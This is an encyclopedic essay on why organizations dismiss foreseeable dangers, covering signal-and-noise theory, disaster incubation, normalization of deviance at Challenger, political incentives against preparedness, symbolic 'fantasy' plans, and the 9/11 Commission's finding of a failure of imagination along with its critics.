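# Failures of Imagination and Why Organizations Dismiss Unthinkable Scenarios

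## Explanations for why organizations discount unlikely dangers

Organizations are often unprepared for disasters that somebody had already described, and people commonly call this a failure of imagination. Scholars have offered four main explanations for why organizations set such dangers aside: too many misleading warnings, a gradual build-up of danger inside routine work, rewards that favor waiting, and plans written mainly to reassure. These explanations grew out of different cases and lead to different expectations about who knew what beforehand. They also have different implications for blame, since an organization that receives many misleading warnings can reason well and still ignore the one that proves correct.

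### Signals and noise

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the best-known account of misleading warnings in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of the Japanese attack of December 1941. She distinguished "signals", the clues that pointed to the attack, from "noise", the irrelevant or contradictory material around them. She is still known for this distinction, according to *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), a profile from RAND, where she worked. American intelligence considered Pearl Harbor a possible target. But according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, other reports pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and earlier false alarms had made the country less vigilant.

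When real dangers are rare, even skilled analysts' warnings can be mostly false alarms. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 reports in a year, and 100 of them concern a real danger. Its analysts flag 90% of the real reports and only 5% of the rest. They flag 90 reports correctly and 4,995 mistakenly, so a flagged report has a 1.8% chance of being real. That is about eighteen times the one-in-a-thousand chance for a report picked at random.

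Whether to act on a flag also depends on what is at stake. If *p* is the chance that the flag is real, *L* the loss that acting would avert, and *C* the cost of acting, then acting is worthwhile on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *L*/*C* is greater than 1/*p*. Here 1/*p* is 5,085 divided by 90, so the loss averted must be more than about 56 times the cost. A $1 million precaution that would avert a $30 million loss has an expected benefit of about $530,000, so the agency does better to ignore the flag. If the same precaution would avert a $1 billion loss, the expected benefit is about $17.7 million, and the agency should act even though it will waste the money 98 times in 100. Every flag in the example is probably a false alarm, so the agency has to compare the possible loss with the cost of acting to decide which flags to act on.

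Changes to the screening shift the threshold by very different amounts:

| Screening of the 100,000 reports | Real reports flagged | Mistaken flags | Chance a flag is real | Loss averted must exceed cost by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of real, flags 5% of the rest | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 56 times |
| Catches all real, flags 5% of the rest | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% | 51 times |
| Catches 90% of real, flags 1% of the rest | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 12 times |
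| Two independent checks, each 90% and 5% | 81 | about 250 | 24.5% | 4 times |

Catching every real report barely helps. Adding a second, independent look helps a great deal, even though it means losing 19 of the 100 real reports. An agency may therefore be sensible not to mobilize on a single flag, but it usually isn't sensible to refuse a further check that takes little effort. Even so, checking takes time. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a decision analysis applied to Pearl Harbor, treats the analyst's choice as one between alerting a superior now and waiting to learn more while the situation changes.

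The odds that analysts assign to a danger before screening matter as much as the screening, and those odds depend partly on belief. Suppose the analysts think that one report in 100,000 is real, when the true figure is one in 1,000. The same flag then appears to justify action only if the loss averted is more than 5,500 times the cost of acting. Something like this happened in 1941, when American planners had trouble believing that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that unskilled reading of the signals was a smaller danger than "a poverty of expectations", a fixation on a few familiar threats. Better screening does not correct that fixation, which leaves planners unready for any threat they have not seriously considered.

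In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) argued that no reorganization can prevent intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgments are hedged, and the reforms that follow each failure fade. He put most of the blame on leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less on analysts who miss the data. The usual remedies also cause problems. *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?* (Trujillo, 2012) summarizes the argument that treating every threat as serious is expensive and dulls people's response to the real ones. An official devil's advocate is easy to ignore because everyone knows the dissent is assigned. Betts concluded that some disasters have to be tolerated.

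False alarms also do damage that the simple rule leaves out. In May 1973 the Israeli command put the probability of an Arab attack higher than it would in October, when the attack came. Betts reports that because the chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May, he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and he failed to persuade his colleagues when he was right. A warning that works can also look false, because the attacker may see that surprise is lost and call off the attack. And a forecaster who always predicts calm will usually be right. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted that he had been wrong only twice.

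Betts's thesis that intelligence failures are inevitable is a fairly weak claim, because any screening with an error rate above zero will sometimes fail. How often failures happen is a more useful question, but they are hard to count because an intelligence failure has no agreed definition, according to a 2025 essay in War on the Rocks. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) draws a paradox from Betts's work: accurate signals are always in the pipeline before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. The worked example makes this less puzzling, because the 90 correct flags are in the files alongside 4,995 incorrect ones.

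People seldom assign blame after an event according to this arithmetic. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe how agencies are blamed for both missed attacks and false alarms, even when the outcome may have been unpredictable. They want accuracy measures that separate judgments of probability from judgments of value, as *p* is separated from *L*/*C* above.

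### Slow build-up

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied how a danger can grow for years inside an organization that regards itself as safe. His 1976 paper, *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, compared the public inquiries into three British disasters: the collapse of a coal-waste tip onto a school at Aberfan in 1966, a collision between a train and a heavy road transporter at Hixon in 1968, and the fire at the Summerland leisure center in 1973. Their common features included rigid institutional beliefs, neglect of complaints from outsiders, and what Turner called decoys, visible problems that drew attention away from the real one.

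Aberfan had all of these. The coal industry associated danger with work underground and paid little attention to its waste tips. Local people complained, but they worried mainly about tailings, a fine wet waste, and when the Coal Board agreed to stop tipping them, residents had some reason to think the danger was over. The tip then slid and killed 144 people, 116 of them children.

Turner called the years before a disaster the incubation period, when events that contradict accepted beliefs about hazards pile up and people overlook or misread them. *Disaster Incubation*, an essay that revisits Turner's 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*, stresses that this process is partly psychological and partly social. *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of Portuguese teaching slides on the book's later edition, gives Turner's definition of a disaster, which centers on the collapse of precautions that a culture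 had previously accepted as adequate. The slides add that knowledge of risks is unevenly spread through society, which raises the question of who is surprised when disaster comes; at Aberfan, for example, the villagers were less surprised than the Coal Board.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how such a process can work among careful engineers. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, where two rubber O-rings were supposed to form a seal. The original design was meant to keep hot gas from reaching the rings at all, but on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas reached them and eroded one.

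The engineers treated the erosion as a departure from the design. They studied the damage, calculated how much erosion a ring could withstand, and concluded that the joint had a margin of safety. When erosion on later flights fell within the range they had analyzed, they classed it as an acceptable risk. In January 1985, after the coldest launch to that date, they found soot behind a primary ring, which meant that gas had blown past it. Later that year they found a primary ring in a nozzle joint burned through. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it flight after flight. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, meaning that people came to accept a warning sign as routine because nothing had yet gone wrong. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected to the reasoning about margins. NASA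 had found erosion a third of the way through a ring's radius and spoke of a safety factor of three, although the design allowed for no erosion.

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that built Challenger's boosters, warned in a July 1985 memo that an O-ring failure could cost lives. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA officials challenged their evidence, which was thin, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. The evidence was weak partly because the group compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings, where they saw no clear pattern. The commission that investigated the accident later included the undamaged flights and found that rings had been damaged on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer and on all four flights at 63°F or colder.

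Vaughan concluded that managers and engineers in the Challenger case followed the rules, which had been adjusted to allow the anomaly one flight at a time. She rejected the common account that managers gambled with lives to keep to a schedule, and argued that production pressure acted earlier, by shaping what everybody regarded as normal. An obvious weakness of her account is that a historian who starts from a disaster can nearly always find accepted anomalies before it. Organizations accept small departures all the time, and most of them never lead to anything. Normalcy bias, the individual tendency to read signs of danger as ordinary, may help anomalies become accepted, as may groupthink, in which a close group values agreement above weighing alternatives.

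### Incentives

In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, then both at Harvard Business School, examine events that take people by surprise even though they already had all the information needed to foresee them. Leaders know that the problem exists and is getting worse. But prevention is certain to cost money now, the benefit comes later if at all, and a small, vocal group often gains from leaving things alone. One of their cases is the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. Critics had warned for years that auditors could not be independent of clients who also paid them for consulting, and the accounting industry had lobbied against reform. Bazerman and Watkins also count mental biases and poor internal communication among the causes, but their political argument is the distinctive one. It covers much of what people mean by a black elephant, a danger widely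 known inside an organization but ignored or not reported upward. Fear for one's career also discourages people from raising such dangers.

The best-known statistical evidence on such incentives concerns American voters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) uses election returns, disaster damage and federal spending for US counties outside Alaska in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It divides federal programs into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. It then estimates how a county's vote for the president's party changed with each kind of spending over the preceding three years, controlling for lasting differences between counties and nationwide effects in each year.

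Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but there was no detectable reward for preparedness. Increasing relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, or roughly one additional vote for every $27,000. Federal spending was consistent with this incentive, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

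They also estimated what that balance cost. A 1% increase in a county's preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles was associated with a 0.105% decrease in disaster damage in the current one. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so a 0.105% decrease is about $49.4 million, while 1% of preparedness spending was $6.7 million. That is $7.37 of damage averted per dollar spent within a single cycle. When they included later cycles, assuming 4% interest and a 6% yearly loss of effectiveness, the estimate rose to about $15.

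The $15 estimate is widely cited but less certain than it looks. The standard error on the 0.105 figure implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle estimate, before any assumptions about the future. Healy and Malhotra also note that $15 is an average, and that the next project would probably do less good than those the government had already chosen. Even the low end of the range exceeds a dollar, so the case for more preparedness does not depend on the $15 figure.

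Simple short-sightedness does not explain well why voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness. Spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, and voters rewarded preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term no more than longer ones. The form of the spending mattered more, since only relief paid directly to individuals affected votes.

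Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters do not want disaster prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the reverse. The researchers also described a governor seeking re-election, and varied whether the governor had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. Voters had also passed 9 of 11 state referendums devoted to disaster preparedness (82%), compared with 75% of comparable referendums on other subjects.

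Both findings can be true. The researchers told survey respondents what the governor had spent, whereas a voter in a real county sees the relief check and may never hear of the levee. Gilens and colleagues favor this explanation, and they cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. Their sample was not random, and asking about a hypothetical governor is a weak test of willingness to pay more tax. Still, Healy and Malhotra measured votes, not opinions, so their data cannot show whether voters didn't care about prevention spending or didn't know about it. Politicians go unrewarded either way, but the remedy differs considerably because publicity can inform voters who don't know about the spending.

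### Plans that reassure

An organization under pressure to prepare can also relieve that pressure by writing a plan. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke collected examples of what he called fantasy documents, plans for rare and enormous events that rest on little experience and that nobody could carry out as written. Clarke argues that their main purpose is symbolic. Organizations use them to assure regulators and the public that experts have the problem under control, which allows an activity to go ahead.

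Clarke's cases include the oil industry's plans for containing and recovering a large spill in Prince William Sound, Alaska. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in March 1989 and lost about 11 million gallons of oil, the barge meant to carry the first equipment was out of service for repairs. It took more than twelve hours to arrive, instead of the roughly five hours stated in the plan. No crew had ever recovered most of a spill that size from open water. Clarke also examined the evacuation plan for the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island and American plans to evacuate cities before a nuclear war.

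Clarke found that planners with no experience of an event draw on experience of a milder one. They reason that evacuating a city before a nuclear attack is like evacuating it before a hurricane, and they use the comparison to produce unjustified numbers and timetables. Many planners believe what they write, and Clarke does not accuse them of lying. Their belief is part of the danger, because once a plan is finished they see no reason to keep worrying. The idea is difficult to apply because a plan's failure does not prove it was a fantasy. Sound plans also fail, and any plan for an unprecedented event has to draw on experience of something else.

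### How to tell the explanations apart

Investigators seldom collect the warnings that came to nothing, though these are the most telling evidence of whether noise or incentives led an organization to dismiss a danger. If noise was the problem, a reader who did not know the outcome would be unable to pick the true warning out of a fair sample from the same files. If incentives were the problem, that reader could pick it out, and so could the leaders at the time, whose private papers would show them conceding the danger while they put off the expense. Investigators who gather only the warnings that came true cannot run this test, and hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable a known outcome was, will make each warning look clearer than it did at the time.

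When an organization gradually comes to accept a danger, the change shows in its written standards. The same anomaly should recur while waivers and revised criteria move the limit for accepting it, and newcomers and outsiders should be more alarmed than the staff. Random variation would not explain why the limits drift in one direction.

The effect of incentives can be tested in a way that is closer to an experiment, because one can change the reward without changing the information. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for a highly visible preparedness program called Project Impact. Healy and Malhotra report that the change in the Democratic vote from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9 points more favorable in those counties than elsewhere. This is what one would expect if voters reward preparedness they can see, but Healy and Malhotra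 call the result only suggestive because the agency did not choose the communities at random.

Drills show whether a plan is a fantasy document. An organization that intends to use its plan will staff it, pay for the equipment and hold exercises that it might fail, while one that wants the plan for its symbolic value will keep the text up to date but avoid realistic tests. When noise obscures a danger, the organization may have no plan at all, because nobody has singled that danger out.

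Real cases mix these patterns, and Challenger has most of them. The temperature data were sparse, the standard for acceptable erosion had loosened over four years, and Thiokol had an important customer to please. Vaughan's reading differs from one based on incentives over whether the managers who approved the launch believed the joint was safe enough to fly. Vaughan concluded that they did, and noted that engineers who objected the night before the launch had accepted the erosion on earlier flights.

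## The 9/11 Commission's finding and its critics

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of the Islamist network al Qaeda hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. Congress and President George W. Bush created a bipartisan commission to establish what had gone wrong, and its ten members published their report in July 2004. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the report's eleventh chapter, describes the government's failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. In the report's summary, the commissioners called the failure of imagination the most important.

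A failure of imagination can mean that nobody conceived of an event, or that people conceived of it but did not take it seriously enough to plan for it. Most of the Commission's evidence concerns dangers that somebody had already described. The Commission wrote of suicide hijacking that "the possibility was imaginable, and imagined".

### How large a danger officials pictured

In July 1995 American intelligence agencies predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States in a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint assessment for policymakers. They named the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable points. They also noted that the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 had meant to kill a great many people. The Commission considered the estimate an excellent summary of what was known at the time.

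Over the next two years the agencies learned that Osama bin Laden ran his own terrorist group, with its own commanders and targets. They left this out of their 1997 update, the last national estimate on terrorism before the attacks. The update mentioned bin Laden in three sentences and did not mention al Qaeda. Analysts kept writing about bin Laden in specialized papers and daily briefings, but an estimate reaches more readers, including members of Congress, and gives officials who disagree a chance to debate.

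Richard Clarke coordinated counterterrorism at the White House under Bill Clinton and then under George W. Bush. On September 4, 2001, he sent a memo to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, describing two schools of thought about al Qaeda. Some officials implicitly treated it as a nuisance that killed about twenty Americans every 18 to 24 months, while others saw it as the spearhead of radical Islam. The Commission conceded that existing policy might have been proportionate if al Qaeda was only a nuisance. Al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans by then. That record made a modest effort look reasonable, but it was a poor guide to the largest attack such people might attempt, since the 1993 World Trade Center bombers had already tried to kill far more people than they did.

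In the same memo Clarke asked Rice to imagine the day after an attack that had killed hundreds of Americans. The commissioners take his choice of "hundreds" rather than "thousands" as a sign that even the most alarmed official underestimated the scale of a possible attack. One word is weak evidence for this, since Clarke may have picked a number that a skeptical reader would accept, and hundreds of deaths would already have far exceeded anything al Qaeda had done to Americans.

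### Aircraft as weapons

By the late 1990s the idea of using an aircraft as a weapon was familiar. In 1994 Algerian terrorists hijacked an airliner that they may have meant to fly into the Eiffel Tower, though the Commission thought it more likely that they planned to blow it up over Paris. Early the next year a conspirator in the Philippines told the authorities that he and the organizer of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing had discussed crashing a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1998 the intelligence agencies heard that a group of Libyans hoped to fly a plane into the World Trade Center. A month later an informant walked into an American consulate in East Asia and described a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into an American city. The agencies could not corroborate either of the 1998 reports.

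Such ideas were slow to reach the people who planned aviation security. In 1996, after TWA Flight 800 crashed, Clinton asked Vice President Al Gore to head a commission on aviation security. The Gore Commission consulted experts inside and outside government, but its report focused on the danger of bombs aboard planes and did not mention suicide hijackings or the use of aircraft as weapons. It also criticized lax screening of passengers and their carry-on items. Tighter screening could have hindered hijackers whatever their purpose, so at least one useful precaution did not require foreseeing how they would use the planes.

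In 1998, Clarke went further and ran a paper exercise in which terrorists in Atlanta seized a Learjet, packed it with explosives and set off for Washington. He asked officials from the Pentagon, the Secret Service and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) what they could do about it. The Pentagon officials could send up fighters from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, but they would need to ask the president for rules on when to fire, and no mechanism existed for doing so. The exercise ended without a clear answer. Officials had imagined this kind of attack in enough detail to find a gap in the defenses, but nobody closed it. On September 11, permission to shoot reached the air defense commanders only after the last hijacked plane had crashed.

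In August 1999, the FAA's security intelligence office described ways bin Laden's followers might hijack an airliner, including a "suicide hijacking operation". The analysts judged this unlikely, "an option of last resort", because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of Omar Abdel Rahman, a radical cleric in an American prison. They had some grounds for this, since reports in late 1998 had pointed to a hijacking meant to free Rahman and other prisoners. But the argument applied only to hijackers who wanted something in exchange. Al Qaeda had already used suicide bombers in trucks, and the CIA wrote no analysis of how the group might use a hijacked plane.

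Planners at the North American Aerospace Defense Command assumed that hijacked aircraft would approach from overseas, which would give fighters time to intercept them. The command rehearsed for that scenario, and its planners dropped a proposal to simulate an airliner striking the Pentagon.

Clarke attributed his concern about aircraft more to Tom Clancy's novels than to anything the intelligence agencies told him. He doubted that one more warning would have helped. He told the Commission that threats from al Qaeda and other terrorists had numbered in the tens of thousands, and probably the hundreds of thousands, so a suicide hijacking would have seemed like one more speculative theory. This is the problem of false alarms again, and it partly excuses the officials who did not act on the reports about aircraft.

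### The four-step method

A government with too many warnings needs some way of deciding in advance what to look for. American agencies had spent decades on this after Pearl Harbor, chiefly with the Soviet Union in mind, and had built what The National Interest's *Signs and Portents* calls an "industrial age" system for it. The Commission reduced the approach to four steps:

1. Analysts think through how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
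2. They list the telltale signs that would precede the most dangerous versions.
3. Where they can, the agencies collect intelligence on those signs.
4. The government builds defenses against the most dangerous versions, or at least something that would trigger an earlier warning.

The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had taken over responsibility for warning about terrorism. The Commission found no evidence that anyone had regularly applied the established methods for warning of surprise attack to al Qaeda, except to its efforts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

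The steps might have made a difference in two cases from the summer of 2001. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that bin Laden could be training terrorists in American flight schools. The political scientist Amy Zegart writes in *Spying Blind* (2007) that the memo never reached the top of the FBI or any other intelligence agency. In August agents arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after his behavior at a Minnesota flight school aroused suspicion, but FBI headquarters refused to seek a warrant to search his computer files.

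Nobody at the Counterterrorist Center had done a red-team analysis, one from the attacker's point of view, of how terrorists might use a plane. The Commission believed that such an analysis would soon have exposed the attackers' main difficulty, which was finding someone willing to die and able to fly a large jet. Al Qaeda had never found such a person before. Suspected terrorists who train on large jets or try to buy advanced flight simulators may be trying to solve this problem, so both are signs to watch for.

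With such a list, the agencies could have told their field offices to report any matching case, and somebody would have been looking for information like the Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui arrest. Instead, CIA officers briefed their director, George Tenet, on the arrest in late August under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", and the news had no effect on warning. The FBI's acting director did not hear of the arrest until September 11.

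The Commission argued that any serious study of a suicide hijacking could have led the FAA to harden cockpit doors, put air marshals on domestic flights, expand its no-fly lists and alert crews to a kind of hijacking they had not trained for. Most of these measures would have worked even if no one had identified the plotters.

The commissioners concluded that the methods had not failed, because the government had "not really tried" them. If so, the attacks are weak evidence about whether the methods work. The commissioners also knew which attack had happened when they described what the analysts should have imagined. An analyst in 1999 would have had to repeat the exercise for truck bombs, boats, poison gas and many other threats. The chapter gives no estimate of how many harmless flight students the warning signs would have picked out. Still, asking field offices about suspects who were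 learning to fly large jets would have taken little effort, and the answers would have brought the two reports to the same office.

Philip Zelikow, who had been the Commission's executive director, put the finding more narrowly in *The Twilight War*, an afterword for the tenth anniversary of the attacks. He described the real problem as the agencies' failure to apply their own best practices for warning of attack. The report contains little about those practices. In *Truth to Power?*, Schmitt counted perhaps half a dozen pages, out of nearly 500, that deal directly with intelligence analysis.

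### Whether the reforms fit the diagnosis

A law of December 2004 created a director of national intelligence to lead all the intelligence agencies, a task that had belonged to the head of the CIA. The new director and a new National Counterterrorism Center were the centerpiece of the Commission's plan. *The Perils of Shallow Theory* (Long and Rovner, 2005) criticized the thinking behind the reforms. Falkenrath, who had been Bush's deputy homeland security adviser, admired the Commission's history of the attacks but argued in *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) that the Commission's recommendations did not follow from its own analysis of events.

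Paul Pillar, a former senior CIA analyst, set out this argument at length in *Unintelligent Design*, published in The National Interest. He argued that the idea of a national director predated the attacks by years, so it could not be a response to what the investigation uncovered. Rovner and Long (2015) also note in *Did the New Spooks on the Block Really Fix U.S. Intelligence?* that reformers had sought a single powerful office for decades. But the age of the idea settles little, because an older proposal can still address problems that the investigation found.

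Pillar is more persuasive about the errors. In January 2000 the CIA watched al Qaeda operatives meet in Malaysia and learned that one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, held an American visa. He flew to Los Angeles that month with another future hijacker, Nawaf al-Hazmi. The CIA did not put al-Mihdhar on the State Department's watch list until August 23, 2001. Pillar observes that overloaded officers had failed to use an existing watch-listing procedure, and that another layer of management would not fix this.

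The chapter contains more support for the reform than Pillar allows. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, could have identified al-Hazmi from its own database, but it waited to be asked. The head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit did not think it was his job to direct what happened next. In December 1998, Tenet had written "We are at war" in a memo calling for an all-out effort. The NSA's director believed the memo applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought Tenet was addressing everyone else. A chief with authority over all the agencies could plausibly prevent such confusion.

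Centralizing the intelligence agencies is a much less obvious answer to a failure of imagination than to a failure of management. Giving leadership of the agencies to a new office does not make anyone write down the signs of a coming suicide hijacking. Centralization may even discourage unusual ideas, and Pillar notes that many who want the agencies to work more closely together also want them to avoid groupthink. The critics therefore have a strong case about imagination, which the commissioners ranked as the most important failure, and a weaker one about management.

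The judge Richard Posner doubted that a central chief could have put the information together. In a 2004 review, quoted at length in Postrel's *Dynamist Dissent on the 9/11 Commission*, he argued that there is too much information for any one database and that agencies have good security reasons to limit sharing. A partial test of the reorganization came in December 2009, when a passenger tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit. Critics again complained that nobody had connected the available information, and this time, Pillar writes, they mainly blamed the new director and the new center. The near miss shows that the reorganization did not eliminate the problem, though a single case cannot show whether it helped on balance.

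Falkenrath also objected that the four failures do not explain how different policies could have prevented the attacks. The commissioners conceded much of this. They thought watch-listing alone probably would not have stopped the plot, because al Qaeda adapted when some of its operatives could not enter the country and because neither al-Mihdhar nor al-Hazmi was a pilot. Clarke admitted to them that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the new administration had acted on it immediately.

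### Organization

Zegart argues that the trouble was the intelligence agencies' failure to adapt to the end of the Cold War, not a lack of foresight. She attributes this failure to their cultures, promotion incentives and fragmented structure. The FBI had declared terrorism its top priority in 1998, yet in September 2001 only 6% of its staff worked on it. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had assigned five analysts to bin Laden. Zegart counts 11 occasions on which the CIA might have disrupted the plot and 12 for the FBI, while the Commission lists ten for the two agencies together.

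Her best evidence dates from before the attacks, so it avoids much of the distortion of hindsight. She traced what happened to all 340 recommendations about intelligence in a dozen unclassified studies published between 1991 and 2001. The government fully carried out 35, or about 10%, and took no action on 268. In a blog post, *9/11* (2007), she added that most of the 35 were suggestions to study the problem further. She also found that 84% of the 340 concerned poor information sharing, poor teamwork, weak priorities or poor human intelligence, the same weaknesses that investigators identified after the attacks.

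These figures show that officials knew about the defects and left them alone, but not that repairing the defects would have stopped the hijackers. The four headings are also broad enough to cover most intelligence failures. Zegart had first planned to compare agencies that adapted well with agencies that adapted badly, but she dropped the plan partly because the officials she consulted agreed that none had done particularly well. That left her no successful agency to compare with the CIA and FBI. In *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?*, Zegart, Rovner and Long (2006) debated whether there had been an "adaptation failure" at all, so the Commission's critics do not share a rival diagnosis.

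The Commission's report already contains much of Zegart's case. The commissioners described the missed opportunities as symptoms of a broader inability to adapt, and two of the four failures they identified, capabilities and management, are organizational. The dispute is mainly over which failure did the most harm, and the answer varies with the episode. Zegart's account fits the Phoenix memo well, since an agent imagined the danger and his organization did not act on the warning. It fits the Gore Commission badly, because that temporary body consulted widely and had no stake in the habits of the CIA or FBI, yet still did not consider that hijackers might want to crash the plane.

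### Policy priorities

Other critics hold that the intelligence agencies warned clearly enough and that presidents did too little. In CBS News' *Michael Morell on 9/11, the CIA and Afghanistan, Part 1*, Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, calls its warnings about al Qaeda the "loudest and most persistent" in the agency's history. Pillar, in Columbia University Press' *Paul Pillar on the Pretend Fix of U.S. Intelligence*, accuses the Commission's staff of omitting much of the agencies' accurate work. Seet, in an article on whether the attacks support the claim that intelligence failures are inevitable, concludes that policymakers were warned of the general danger but not of the plot, and that the failure lay as much in their response as in the warning.

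Morell and Pillar were defending an agency they had worked for. The Commission had quoted a book that Pillar published months before the attacks. Pillar, who was head of analysis at the Counterterrorist Center until 1999, cautioned in it against redefining counterterrorism around "catastrophic" attacks, correctly noting that most of the terrorism the country was likely to face would be of other kinds. Other observers did not think the warnings were clear. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failure* (2002), partisan agendas had distorted national threat assessments, which then directed resources to the wrong places.

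Clinton, Bush and their top advisers all told the Commission that they had understood the danger. The commissioners did not entirely believe them. They inferred from the "character and pace" of policy that neither president had grasped how many people al Qaeda might kill, or how soon. This inference is shaky, because presidents who understood the danger but found no acceptable remedy would also have moved slowly. Clinton was facing impeachment and preparing for a possible war with Serbia. General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, developed as many as 13 options for strikes and recommended none. The commissioners complained of a "narrow and unimaginative menu of options". *Institutionalizing Imagination* (Miller, 2015) quotes Posner's reply that the options were varied and imaginative, but that none was feasible for political or operational reasons.

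The Commission has better evidence in the options that officials never discussed, as distinct from those they weighed and rejected. Both administrations regarded an invasion of Afghanistan, where bin Laden had his sanctuary, as practically inconceivable, and agencies never formally deliberated on it together. The Commission also found no sign that anyone had offered Clinton a smaller deployment of soldiers or intelligence officers. Yet American forces were at war in Afghanistan within a month of the attacks, so the main obstacle had been political support. As far as the Commission could determine, no polling organization had thought terrorism important enough to ask about in a major national survey in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001.

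If a failure of imagination includes not taking a known danger seriously enough to plan for it, then giving a danger low priority can count as one. A definition this broad makes the Commission's finding hard to refute but also less useful, because a president who cannot imagine an attack needs different help from one who can imagine it but lacks the votes to act.

Clarke and Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, believed that attention from top officials could prevent attacks, as they thought it had before the millennium celebrations. In December 1999 Berger met senior officials every day, and the authorities caught Ahmed Ressam as he brought explosives from Canada to bomb Los Angeles airport. Zegart shows that the arrest owed little to those meetings. Diana Dean, a customs inspector, noticed that Ressam was fidgety as he drove off a ferry, and the customs service was not on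 heightened alert.

The Commission agreed about the arrest and attributed much of the nationwide vigilance that followed to publicity. Ressam's capture dominated television news for a week, whereas most of the warnings in the summer of 2001 stayed secret. In a message in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inside the 911 Commission*, Zelikow called this comparison one of the most neglected observations in the report. But publicity can also expose sources and spread alarm over threats that come to nothing.

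### Making imagination routine

The commissioners thought it crucial to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". The CIA's director, William Colby, had tried something similar after Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, when he proposed a formal devil's advocate for the intelligence agencies. *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* recounts how the initiative ended without a decision to create one.

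Tenet set up the CIA's Red Cell the day after the 2001 attacks, nearly three years before the Commission reported. Clement's *The Early Years of Intel Integration* describes it as a small group, mainly of analysts, that began with terrorist threats and came to cover most regions and subjects. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, Tenet asked it to tell him things that others didn't and to make senior officials uncomfortable. In WORLD's *Red Cell insider*, a former member guesses that if an analyst had predicted the attacks on the day before they happened, colleagues would have laughed. The 2004 law went further by requiring the new director to ensure that agencies did red-team analysis where appropriate.

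Outsiders know little about the results because much of the Red Cell's work is secret, and a warning that leads to a successful precaution may leave no visible event to count. The FAA's experience with a red team before the attacks is discouraging. The team covertly tested airport security and reported weaknesses that terrorists could easily exploit. The agency's leaders ignored it, as can happen when nobody has to respond to a red team's findings.

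Concentrating on one danger also takes people away from others. In a 2021 article in Responsible Statecraft, a former intelligence officer recalls that so many colleagues moved to counterterrorism after the attacks that they got in each other's way, while coverage of other subjects shrank. *Erik Dahl reviews Amy Zegart, Spying Blind* points out that the Department of Homeland Security, created in response to 9/11, failed to understand the rise of domestic terrorism until the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021. In Brookings' *The 9/11 Commission Report*, a witness before Congress had cautioned that intelligence work also depends on good judgment, ordinary patrolling and a sensible allocation of resources.

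About 23 years after the attacks, Robin Champ, a former strategy chief at the Secret Service, asked in HSToday's *Have We Conquered the Failure of Imagination?* whether the government had ever made imagination routine. She described Hamas's October 2023 attack on Israel as a similar failure and called for dedicated foresight units and better training for strategists. She did not measure whether existing units have prevented anything.

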